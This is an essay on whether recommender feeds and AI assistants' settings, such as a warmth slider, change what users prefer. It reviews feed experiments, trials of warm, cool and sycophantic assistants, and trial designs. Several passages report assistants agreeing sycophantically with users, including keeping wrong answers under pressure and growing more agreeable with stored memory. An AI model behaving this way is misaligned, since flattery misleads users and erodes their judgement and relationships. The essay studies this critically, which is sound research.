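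Users had also chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have attended college and read more hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default may want more control than others, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A future experiment could test it by clearing the list of followed accounts for a random half of the people who switch away from the algorithmic feed.

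*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed that showed people only accounts they had reposted before. Even with the same accounts, the simulated users engaged less overall and spread their attention more evenly across them. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges to change whom people follow left their follow networks as they were.

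Random assignment on X changed which accounts people followed, and following an account is an expressed preference. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a recommender can change what people ask to see, but it does not show that anyone's taste changed. Some of these users may always have had a taste for conservative activists but never come across them before, as with the films on MovieLens.

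### What bots can separate

When someone watches one partisan video after another, she may have wanted to watch them or the site may have steered her to them. Bots have no tastes, so researchers can fix what a bot watches and record what the site recommends in response. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, each with a new account, in six groups of 60 ranging from far left to far right. The researchers recorded YouTube's recommendations after every video a bot watched.

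That study found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left, while *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's leaned towards Republican videos. To check that popularity alone did not produce the lean, the TikTok researchers estimated what their bots would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos purely by measures such as views, likes and followers.

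Results differ even for a single platform. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit of 800 political channels that found YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral content over extreme content, and another that found filter bubbles, particularly for right-leaning users. YouTube can change its algorithm at any time, so careful audits done a year apart may reach different results and both be correct.

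Gauthier and colleagues made a similar comparison with real accounts by saving the first 100 posts that a participant would have seen under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent of the chronological one. The change in opinions may therefore be due as much to seeing less news as to seeing more conservative posts.

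Researchers can use bots to measure how strongly a system reacts to a given history, but not how a person reacts to the system in turn. For an assistant, they could send the same scripted messages from accounts with different settings and saved memories, and measure how much the replies differ.

### Why the results differ

The length of an experiment explains little about whether it finds an effect. A three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram changed no attitudes, but a week-long experiment on X changed users' feelings towards the opposing political party.

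The strength of the treatment explains more. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of the typical Facebook user's feed, and 55 percent of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting these like-minded political posts by a third, as Nyhan and colleagues did, would remove only a little over 1 percent of the feed. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts alone made up 10.6 percent of the feed, and the extension removed 91 percent of them from view. By this rough calculation, their treatment removed about seven times as much material that could plausibly affect feelings about politics. They also recruited only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds.

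Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. On X, views about current events changed but party loyalty did not, perhaps because people form views on current events as the news comes in but have held their party loyalty for years. This matches the experiments on choice, in which weak preferences changed most. The null results on Facebook and the positive result on X may also conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations, which is the size of the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found, though the two studies asked different questions.

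It also matters when attitudes are measured. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side right after they read each post. They felt better about their own side and worse about the other after posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after posts from a chronological timeline. Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes from two weeks to three months into their experiment and found no such difference. Both findings could be right if the feelings fade between sessions, as anger and sadness did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

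Participants in the Facebook and Instagram experiments had also used algorithmic feeds beforehand. If the algorithm had already shaped their opinions and the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo the effect. A more drastic experiment in 2018 supports this. Gauthier and colleagues point out that polarisation fell among people who deactivated Facebook altogether, and so lost both the algorithm and the accounts they followed.

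The algorithm on X seems to have shifted mainly the views of Republicans and independents, and hardly those of Democrats, although the sample was too small to be certain. This fits only the half of Dean and Morgenstern's rule that says people move toward content they like. If people also moved away from content they dislike, Democrats should have become more liberal. The simple exposure rule doesn't fit the result for Democrats either, since it would have made them more conservative.

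### From feeds to assistants

A feed selects content made by other people, whereas a steerable assistant writes its own replies, and its settings change its manner towards one person. We can therefore infer little from the political results about the size or direction of any effect of warmth. People on X saw more conservative posts and became more conservative, but a friendly tone is not an argument for a position in the same way.

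Assistants also differ from feeds in how much exposure users get. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feeds, and users could scroll past them. An assistant's manner is present in every reply, which users have to read to get the answer. That might make an assistant's influence stronger, or it might make people tire of the manner sooner.

The finding about films probably applies better to assistants. If an assistant suggested that Ruth try a warmth of 7, she would be more likely to try it, but the suggestion alone would hardly change how much she expected to like it, unless she had no expectation beforehand. Whether she kept that setting would depend mostly on the replies.

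An assistant's saved notes and custom instructions can also persist after a setting changes, much as followed accounts do. Suppose Ruth has spent a year with her assistant's warmth slider at 7, and a researcher moves it back to 4 to see whether she misses the warmth. Over the year, the assistant has saved notes that she likes encouragement, and she has written custom instructions asking it to cheer her on. Its replies may therefore still feel like a 6. If she doesn't complain, the researcher might conclude that the year at 7 had no effect on her taste, when she was still getting most of the warmth she was used to.

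To avoid this, the researcher would have to clear the notes and instructions along with the slider. New users have nothing saved, so an experiment on them would not have this problem. It would also be more likely to catch an early effect like the one on X, where newcomers to the algorithm came within seven weeks to resemble people who had used it all along.

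## What have experiments with assistants found?

Researchers have had people talk to warm, cool, flattering or challenging assistants for up to four weeks. In all the longer trials, the researchers chose the style. Participants reported how much they liked the assistant, how sad they were to lose it, whether they would take a problem to it and whether they wanted more AI company in future. Several of these answers depended on which assistant they had used, though the differences were mostly small. None of the trials seems to have ended by asking participants to set on a slider how much warmth they now wanted.

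### A month at a fixed warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most similar to Ruth's year. The researchers used a steering vector to control "relationship-seeking" in Meta's Llama 3.1, which covers humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They used language models to write about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. They trained the vector so that adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. They set the steering strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

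A system prompt could also have set the style, but users can change a prompted style by asking for a different one. The researchers simulated users who asked partway through a conversation for a friendlier or more tool-like manner. Models with a prompted style shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The trial therefore depended on an assistant that participants could not steer.

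The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. The researchers assigned assistants at random within each study but did not randomly assign people to the studies, so comparisons between a month and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cool assistants.

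After each conversation, people rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm assistants (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cool ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. The rise in the cool assistants' ratings therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

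Fatigue could explain why ratings of the warm assistants fell, and familiarity could explain why ratings of the cool ones rose. A shift in users' standard of comparison could explain both changes, since a warm manner would stop seeming special and a cool one would stop seeming cold. The trial cannot separate these explanations because no participant switched from one manner to another. General boredom with the study is a poor explanation because it would have lowered the ratings of both kinds of assistant. Participants found the warm and cool assistants equally helpful throughout the month.

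The effects of warmth peaked when λ was about 0.5. At that level, people found the assistant most engaging, became most attached to it and wanted the most AI companionship afterwards. The effects were weaker at 1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their assistant at 0.28. If Ruth's tastes are typical, she might turn her slider up from a cool default and stop well short of the top.

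The vector also changed how sycophantic the model was, not only its tone. On a standard test, the model gave sycophantic answers 37 percent of the time at a strength of −1.5, slightly beyond the range used in the trial, and 89 percent of the time at 1.5. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more often.

### Sadness at stopping

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher with the warm assistants. They rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all assistants, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Participants also felt less understood by their assistant each week, and this decline was also faster with the warm ones.

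The researchers interpret these results as showing that participants kept wanting the assistant after their liking for it faded. The difference between warm and cool assistants is sound evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because most of it came in the last week, when they were about to lose the assistant. It may reflect sadness about the ending rather than a stronger drive to seek the assistant out.

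The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals by fitting one line to each person's ratings of the assistant and another to their separation distress. For 23 percent of people, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers count as a sign of dependency. Warm assistants raised this share by about 4 percentage points compared with cool ones, or one extra person for every 23 who used a warm assistant. Discussing emotional matters with a warm assistant, rather than debating policy with a cool one, led to one extra case for every 11 people.

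This count is based only on whether each line slopes up or down, so a nearly flat line counts as much as a steep one. Average liking fell with the warm assistants and rose with the cool ones, so more users of warm assistants would meet the "liking fell" condition even if distress had risen equally in both groups. Some of the extra cases may just be people who got tired of the warmth.

The result most relevant to later preferences comes from asking people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, users of the warm assistants rated this likelihood 5.8 points higher out of 100 than users of the cool ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), adjusted for their ratings beforehand. Among people who had only one session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. Talking about emotional matters for a month raised the rating by 7.5 points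 compared with talking about policy.

The two studies measured preferences at different times, so they don't establish that a month of use changes preferences but one conversation doesn't. People in the month-long trial answered at the end of their last session, while people in the one-conversation study answered after weeks without the assistant. The month's effect might also have faded after such a gap, but nobody asked those participants again.

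The question was also about companionship in general, not warmth. Before the trial, participants rated how warm, sociable and human-like their ideal assistant would be. Asking them again at the end would have tested almost directly for the kind of change that Ruth's slider might record, but the paper describes these ratings only as a pre-trial measure.

One measure recorded what participants did rather than their questionnaire answers. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44 percent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had one session, although this is one of the comparisons that was not randomized. Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye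 to warm assistants than to cool ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest assistant, 16 percent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other steering strengths.

Neither warmth nor memory had a detectable effect on emotional or social health. For warmth, the confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm is likely small. Users clearly noticed the memory, but it made the assistant no more engaging, likeable or helpful, though they did see it as slightly more like a friend.

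Smaller studies also suggest that what people enjoy is a poor guide to their wellbeing. *Confiding in AI* (2026) analysed 36,027 conversational turns from a 21-day trial in which 52 people used the companion app Replika. It found no correlation between preference and wellbeing, but with so few people it could have detected only a fairly strong one.

### Three weeks of agreement

A user who asks an assistant for more encouragement may get sycophancy, the habit of affirming the user's views whether or not that is warranted. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people prefer assistants that validate them unconditionally, even though such replies can harm their judgement.

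In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of assistants over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so agreeing with them could do some harm.

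Each week, people rated on a 7-point scale how inclined they were to take personal problems to the assistant and to close friends and family. They were still more inclined to turn to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Much of the difference seems to have come from feeling understood, and little from feeling more certain about what to do.

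This may be less of a change in preference than it seems. The weekly question was about the assistant each person was using, and someone with a more pleasant assistant might be more willing to consult it without liking AI advice or flattery any more than before. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, which fits this explanation. If people's taste had grown with exposure, the difference should have widened from week to week.

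Sycophantic assistants also affected how people viewed their relationships, which is better evidence that their standards changed. Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. Friends had presumably not changed, so people may have begun to compare them with an assistant that was easier to talk to.

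Another experiment in the same paper bears on whether three weeks of agreement would make people choose more of it, but does not answer that question. The researchers had 500 new participants talk briefly to all three kinds of assistant, labelled only A, B and C, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent of them, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

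The 54.6 percent shows what these 500 people chose after a few minutes. The people who spent three weeks with an assistant were not given the choice, so the experiment does not show whether three weeks of flattery would raise or lower that share. The habituation that Kirk and colleagues found gives some reason to expect it to fall.

The neutral assistant in these experiments was also unlike the assistants most people use. Ibrahim and colleagues passed its replies through the language model a second time to remove any leftover praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic. On one test, it agreed with the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the objective version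 and 90 percent for the most sycophantic one.

In a single session, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. On a 5-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the objective assistant at 3.76 and with the ordinary one at 4.41. They also found the objective one less respectful. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Much as with warmth, adding sycophancy seems to stop raising approval near the level current assistants already provide. If so, a slider that allowed more sycophancy would offer most people little they wanted, at least at first.

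The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective assistant ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the most sycophantic version. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between assistants. Naveed and Fain point out that their prompts changed the assistants' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective assistant disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

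### Taking problems to AI instead of people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall an emotional event and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Afterward, participants said whether they would want to talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

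The choices people made at the start suggest an explanation for this result other than a strong pull towards AI. The first column of figures below comes from the paper's group sizes for the 944 people whose later choices the researchers analysed.

| Partner in the experiment | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI hardly changed the overall share of people who wanted to talk to one. Most of the gap opened because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, having found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. This looks more like learning from experience than a new taste for AI. However, the two questions were worded slightly differently, and people may have been less worried about a future event than about the one they had just recalled.

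In the same experiment, people who asked for an AI and got one rated the conversation highly. People who asked for a human but got an AI rated it lower, even though another language model judged the AI's replies equally empathic in both cases. Getting what they asked for may have improved the experience, or people who choose AI may enjoy it more. This comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the requests weren't randomly assigned.

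The same paper follows up a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial.

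Over the month, the share of people who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those with personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those with non-personal topics. The increase therefore seems to have required personal conversations with the assistant, not just daily use.

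However, the groups were not well matched before the trial: 31.6 percent of the people in the personal-topic group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2 percent in the non-personal group. Random assignment rarely leaves a gap that wide in groups of this size, and the many dropouts and exclusions may have contributed to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial difference and still found a clear effect.

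The trial provides less evidence about the effects of the assistant's manner. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the assistant than those with text. But the voices affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal use may remove some of the voices' effect. Heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent. The trial did not assign people to heavy use, so loneliness could have caused it or resulted from it.

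In a shorter Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you*, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking an assistant for relationship advice. They felt closer to it each day whether or not it knew anything about them, which matches the weak effects of memory that Kirk and colleagues found. They also came to think it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots and tell them intimate things.

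Users whose assistant had no personal information about them, or remembered their earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Users whose assistant drew on a questionnaire they had filled in did not. The researchers speculate that the questionnaire-based assistant seemed more like a machine and so a less natural substitute for a person. The difference between this assistant and the one without personal information was statistically clear for advice from experts but not quite for advice from friends. The study also had no group that used no AI, so it cannot show that talking to an assistant caused the fall in comfort.

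Trials have produced mixed results on whether people grow closer to an assistant. Closeness rose during DeepMind's five-day trial, and people came to feel slightly more understood during the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the four-week British trial, people came to feel less understood. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times in three weeks and liked it less as they went on. Mitsuku was a much cruder program, so it is not surprising that people got bored with it. The later trials used different models, topics and lengths of conversation, any of which might explain their different results.

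### Moving opinions

An assistant can also change what people think about the topic they discuss with it. Naveed and Fain cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that political conversations with a sycophantic assistant made people more extreme and more certain. Hackenburg and colleagues used chatbots to argue for political positions. Personalizing the arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, as *Tailored to you* recounts, and the choice of model and rhetorical strategy mattered more.

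Style made less difference in Naveed and Fain's own study. People changed their rating of a policy statement in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between the four assistants. Those who talked to the objective assistant moved more towards disagreeing with the statements, and they lost confidence in their opinion in 14 percent of discussions, compared with 4 percent for the ordinary assistant. The confidence result became uncertain once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. A user who sets an assistant to be agreeable might therefore meet fewer doubts about her views and have fewer chances to notice this effect of the setting.

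### When users choose for themselves

No published trial appears to have let people set an assistant's style and then followed them over time. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) comes closest. Its participants used sliders to adjust an assistant's personality during a task, and after the initial set-up they could move one slider per turn. The study was short, and the researchers say they did not capture how people's preferred settings might change with longer use. Some participants may have moved the sliders out of curiosity, and some felt that the assistant did not respond to the change. A longer trial would have to deal with both problems, since either one makes slider settings a poor measure of what people prefer.

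Some of the people Skjuve and colleagues questioned said that customising their AI companion had brought them closer to it, and a few felt more attached. One wrote that it had made "our bond and understanding stronger". Others saw the companion as a tool regardless of its tone. These accounts cannot show whether the customising or the closeness came first, because people who already felt close to a companion may have been more willing to spend time adjusting it.

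Records of real use show little evidence of such a difference. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or requests for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. These signs were about as common among people with custom instructions as among people without them. But custom instructions can ask for anything from pet names to shorter code comments, so an average over all of them could hide an effect of warmth.

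The researchers followed these heavy users for up to three months. Most showed little trend in either direction, while small groups became either more emotional or less emotional in their conversations. If drift is common, it was too slow or too subtle for these classifiers to detect. Heavy users may also have changed most before the study began, as long-time users of X's algorithm may have done.

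In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend they had lost, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to that model. In a November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues, users had already reported some distress at changes to the assistant's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more.

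The episode is only observational evidence of changed preferences. The people who complained were self-selected, and nobody knows what they would have wanted after the same year with a less warm model. They may have acquired a taste for GPT-4o's manner by using it, or they may have stayed with ChatGPT because they liked that manner from the start. The new model also differed in ways other than warmth, and losing any familiar tool without warning is annoying.

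### How large the effects are, and for whom

The two clearest effects of style on later preferences were 5.8 points in the British trial and 0.37 points in the American one, each about 6 percent of its scale. On Ruth's slider, 6 percent would be 0.6 of a point, usually too little to change a choice on ChatGPT's menu.

The British result also allows a rough comparison with the models of retraining. The warm assistants had an average strength of 0.75 and the cool ones −0.75, a difference of three quarters of the range. If that difference moved people's wishes by 6 percent of their range, the response was about 0.08 of the difference between the assistants. That is far below the feedback strength of 0.8 that sent the default to the top of the scale. If a round lasts a month, it is close to the 0.1 per round assumed for the drifting slider. But this comparison treats a wish for companionship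 as a wish for warmth, and a few minutes a day as ordinary use, so the true figure for a warmth setting could be several times larger, or zero.

The experiments also differ from ordinary use because they assigned the assistant's style. A participant who found her assistant cloying had to keep using it that way for a month, whereas Ruth would turn the warmth down. The averages therefore include many people in conditions they would never have kept, and their reactions may be a poor guide to how warmth affects people who choose it and stay with it. If tastes change only when people get a style they don't already like, users who adjust the slider freely should change less than the participants did. They could change more if choosing a setting makes people like it more, or if warmth appeals most to people whose taste for it is already growing.

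## How can a changed preference be told from a revealed one?

Ruth's slider stood at 4 in January and at 7 in December. If she had wanted a 7 all along, the slider revealed her preference, and if the year made her want one, it recorded a change. Her usage log can't settle which of these happened. A simple formula for what goes into a setting helps to explain why:

s = (w − b) / k + e

Here s is where Ruth puts the slider, and w is the warmth she wants. The assistant's warmth with the slider at 0 is b, and each point on the slider adds k. The last term, e, covers everything else that affects the setting, such as a slip of the thumb or a deliberate exaggeration. If the slider works perfectly (b = 0, k = 1) and e is 0, the setting equals the warmth she wants.

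The log records only the slider setting, s. If s rises from 4 to 7, w may have risen by the same amount. But w could also have stayed at 4 while an update made the assistant three points cooler, or while the slider grew weaker, so that each point added 0.57 instead of 1. A longer log doesn't help, because any series of settings is compatible with a constant w if the other terms can vary. Even a developer who knew that w had risen would not know whether the assistant caused the rise.

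### The people who pick warmth

A developer could instead compare users who choose warm settings with users who choose cool ones. These groups probably differed before they chose a setting, and a study of political news shows how large such differences can be.

De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, had 7,298 Americans each read one of three articles. One from right-leaning Fox News opposed legalising marijuana, one from left-leaning MSNBC supported it, and one from the Food Network was about groceries. Some participants chose their article. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most opposed to legalisation, those who chose Fox averaged 0.44 after reading, and those who chose MSNBC averaged 0.28.

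Other participants said which article they would choose but got one at random. The *Supplementary Appendix for “Persuading the Enemy”* reports that, after reading the MSNBC article, those who would have chosen Fox averaged 0.42 and those who would have chosen MSNBC averaged 0.29. So even when both groups read the same article, about four fifths of the gap remained. A researcher who saw only the people who chose their article would have overestimated the articles' effect several times over.

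That remaining gap existed before the experiment, but the news could still have helped create it, because people who prefer Fox may have watched the channel for years. Similarly, a new user who asks for warmth may have come to prefer it while using another company's assistant.

### Answers given for effect

People also adjust what they express to influence what they get later. For example, someone may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. The 657 people in their analysis each listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The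 first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the second.

Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and spent less time on each song. All the songs came from the same random pool, so differences in the music cannot explain these results.

Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of buttons that the instructions never mentioned. In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent described using such tactics on real platforms, though this figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk.

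A slider gives people less reason to be tactical, since Ruth can ask directly for what she wants. But she might pick 7 hoping to get a 5, if she thinks the assistant holds back. She might also turn the warmth down before asking for comments on a job application, because she expects a warm assistant to flatter her. Ratings leave more room for tactics. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

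Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question changed the preferences people expressed. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers set the points, so everyone had the same goal. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers asked some of them "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved answers towards the route that had collected more points so far, although the goal had not changed.

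Wording had a small effect, with nine people in each group, and other wordings gave mixed results. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to push answers in one direction significantly pushed them in another. Information on the screen had a clearer effect. In an experiment with 124 people, displaying a score beside each route moved answers towards that score, even though nobody told participants to use it.

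A company could accidentally get a similar result by renaming its warmth slider "encouragement" or adding a note that most people choose 6. Settings might then change even if everyone still wanted the same replies.

### The same setting, a different assistant

The assistant's manner can change even if nobody moves the slider. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then gave five language models these conversations as background and asked them to respond to personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used another model to check whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

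Three models became most agreeable when the background was a short profile of the student, like the ones memory features store. Agreement rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25 percent more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

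Llama 4 Scout also agreed 15 percent more after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student. According to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

These results concern agreement rather than warmth, and companies have since released newer models. Still, the results suggest that two people with the same setting can have noticeably different assistants. Suppose Ruth's saved notes make her assistant one point warmer over the year. If she still wants a 4, she will lower the slider to 3 and seem to want less warmth than before. If her taste has risen to 5, she will leave the slider at 4, and the log will show no change. A developer could detect such a shift in the assistant by sending the same test messages to copies of consenting users' accounts every month and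 scoring the replies for warmth.

A control may also do less than its label suggests. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Firefox maker Mozilla, examined YouTube's controls with the help of 22,722 volunteers. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "dislike" 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that many used the controls by trial and error. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3 percent of participants had seen no change in their recommendations.

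A warmth slider probably works better than these buttons, because it can change the model's instructions directly. But in the short study of personality sliders, some participants felt that moving a slider had made no difference. A weak control makes small changes in taste look large. Suppose an assistant has a warmth of 3 with the slider at 0, and each point on the slider adds only a quarter of a point. Ruth gets a warmth of 4 by setting the slider to 4, but to get 4.75 she has to set it to 7. Her logged setting would rise by three points when her taste had moved by three quarters of a point. If the control did nothing, she might give up and leave it at the default, and the company might think she was satisfied.

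### Defaults, breaks and swaps

Random assignment deals with pre-existing differences between users. Suppose a company sets the slider at 3 for half of its new users and at 7 for the other half, chosen at random, and lets everyone move it. The two groups begin with the same tastes and needs on average. If their average settings a year later are 4.6 and 6.2, the default caused the 1.6-point difference. But it may not have changed anyone's taste, because people who never open the menu keep the setting they were given.

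Researchers can remove this inertia by giving users a break from their old settings, then asking them to set a slider that has no starting position. The break also gives short-lived fatigue time to wear off, but if it is too long, a real change in taste might fade too. In the Swedish experiment, the shift in political opinions had shrunk by about two thirds after a week. Researchers should therefore ask for a setting both before and after the break.

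In a crossover trial, each person uses both manners, one after the other, in random order. Comparing people with themselves cancels out lasting differences between them. Medical researchers usually leave a gap between two treatments so that the first does not affect the response to the second. Here, researchers want to measure that effect. If people rate replies at setting 4 lower after a month at setting 7 than after a month at setting 1, the month has affected how they respond to the same replies.

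A swap can also distinguish fatigue from a shifted standard of comparison, which the British trial could not do. People who are only tired of a warm assistant should be relieved to switch to a cool one. If their standard has shifted, the cool assistant should seem colder to them than to people who have used it all along.

### Letting some people choose

A medical treatment may work differently for patients who want it, just as an assistant's warmth may affect users differently if they would choose it. Medical researchers have tried several ways to account for such preferences in patient preference trials. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes one design in which patients with strong preferences get the treatment they want and researchers randomise only the rest. The randomised comparison then covers only patients with weak preferences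 or none.

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, propose a design that includes everyone:

1. All participants say which option they would choose.
2. After some unrelated questions, researchers randomly put each person in a choice group or an assignment group.
3. People in the choice group pick an option, while those in the assignment group get one at random.
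4. Researchers measure the same outcome for everyone.

With only two options, this is enough to work out the effect on the people who would choose each one. Suppose a trial compares a warm assistant with a cool one and measures the setting people want at the end. In the choice group, 60 percent pick the warm assistant, and the whole group later wants a setting of 5.6 on average. People assigned the cool assistant later want an average of 5.0.

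Everyone who would pick the cool assistant gets it in both groups, so these people cannot cause the difference of 0.6. It must come from the 60 percent who would pick the warm one, and for them the effect of having it is

(5.6 − 5.0) / 0.6 = 1.0 point.

If people assigned the warm assistant later want 5.8 on average, then by the same reasoning its effect on those who would have picked the cool one is (5.8 − 5.6) / 0.4 = 0.5 points. In this example, the warm assistant increases how much warmth both groups later want, but the increase is twice as large among those who would have picked it.

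The calculation assumes that a warm assistant has the same effect whether or not a person chose it. The experiments on choice give reason to doubt this, since choosing something seems to make people like it a little more. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' news study used the same design, and its appendix compares people who chose an article with people who got their preferred article by chance. Average opinions were 0.442 and 0.454 for Fox, 0.283 and 0.291 for MSNBC, and 0.351 and 0.357 for the Food Network. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in how willing people were to share what they had read.

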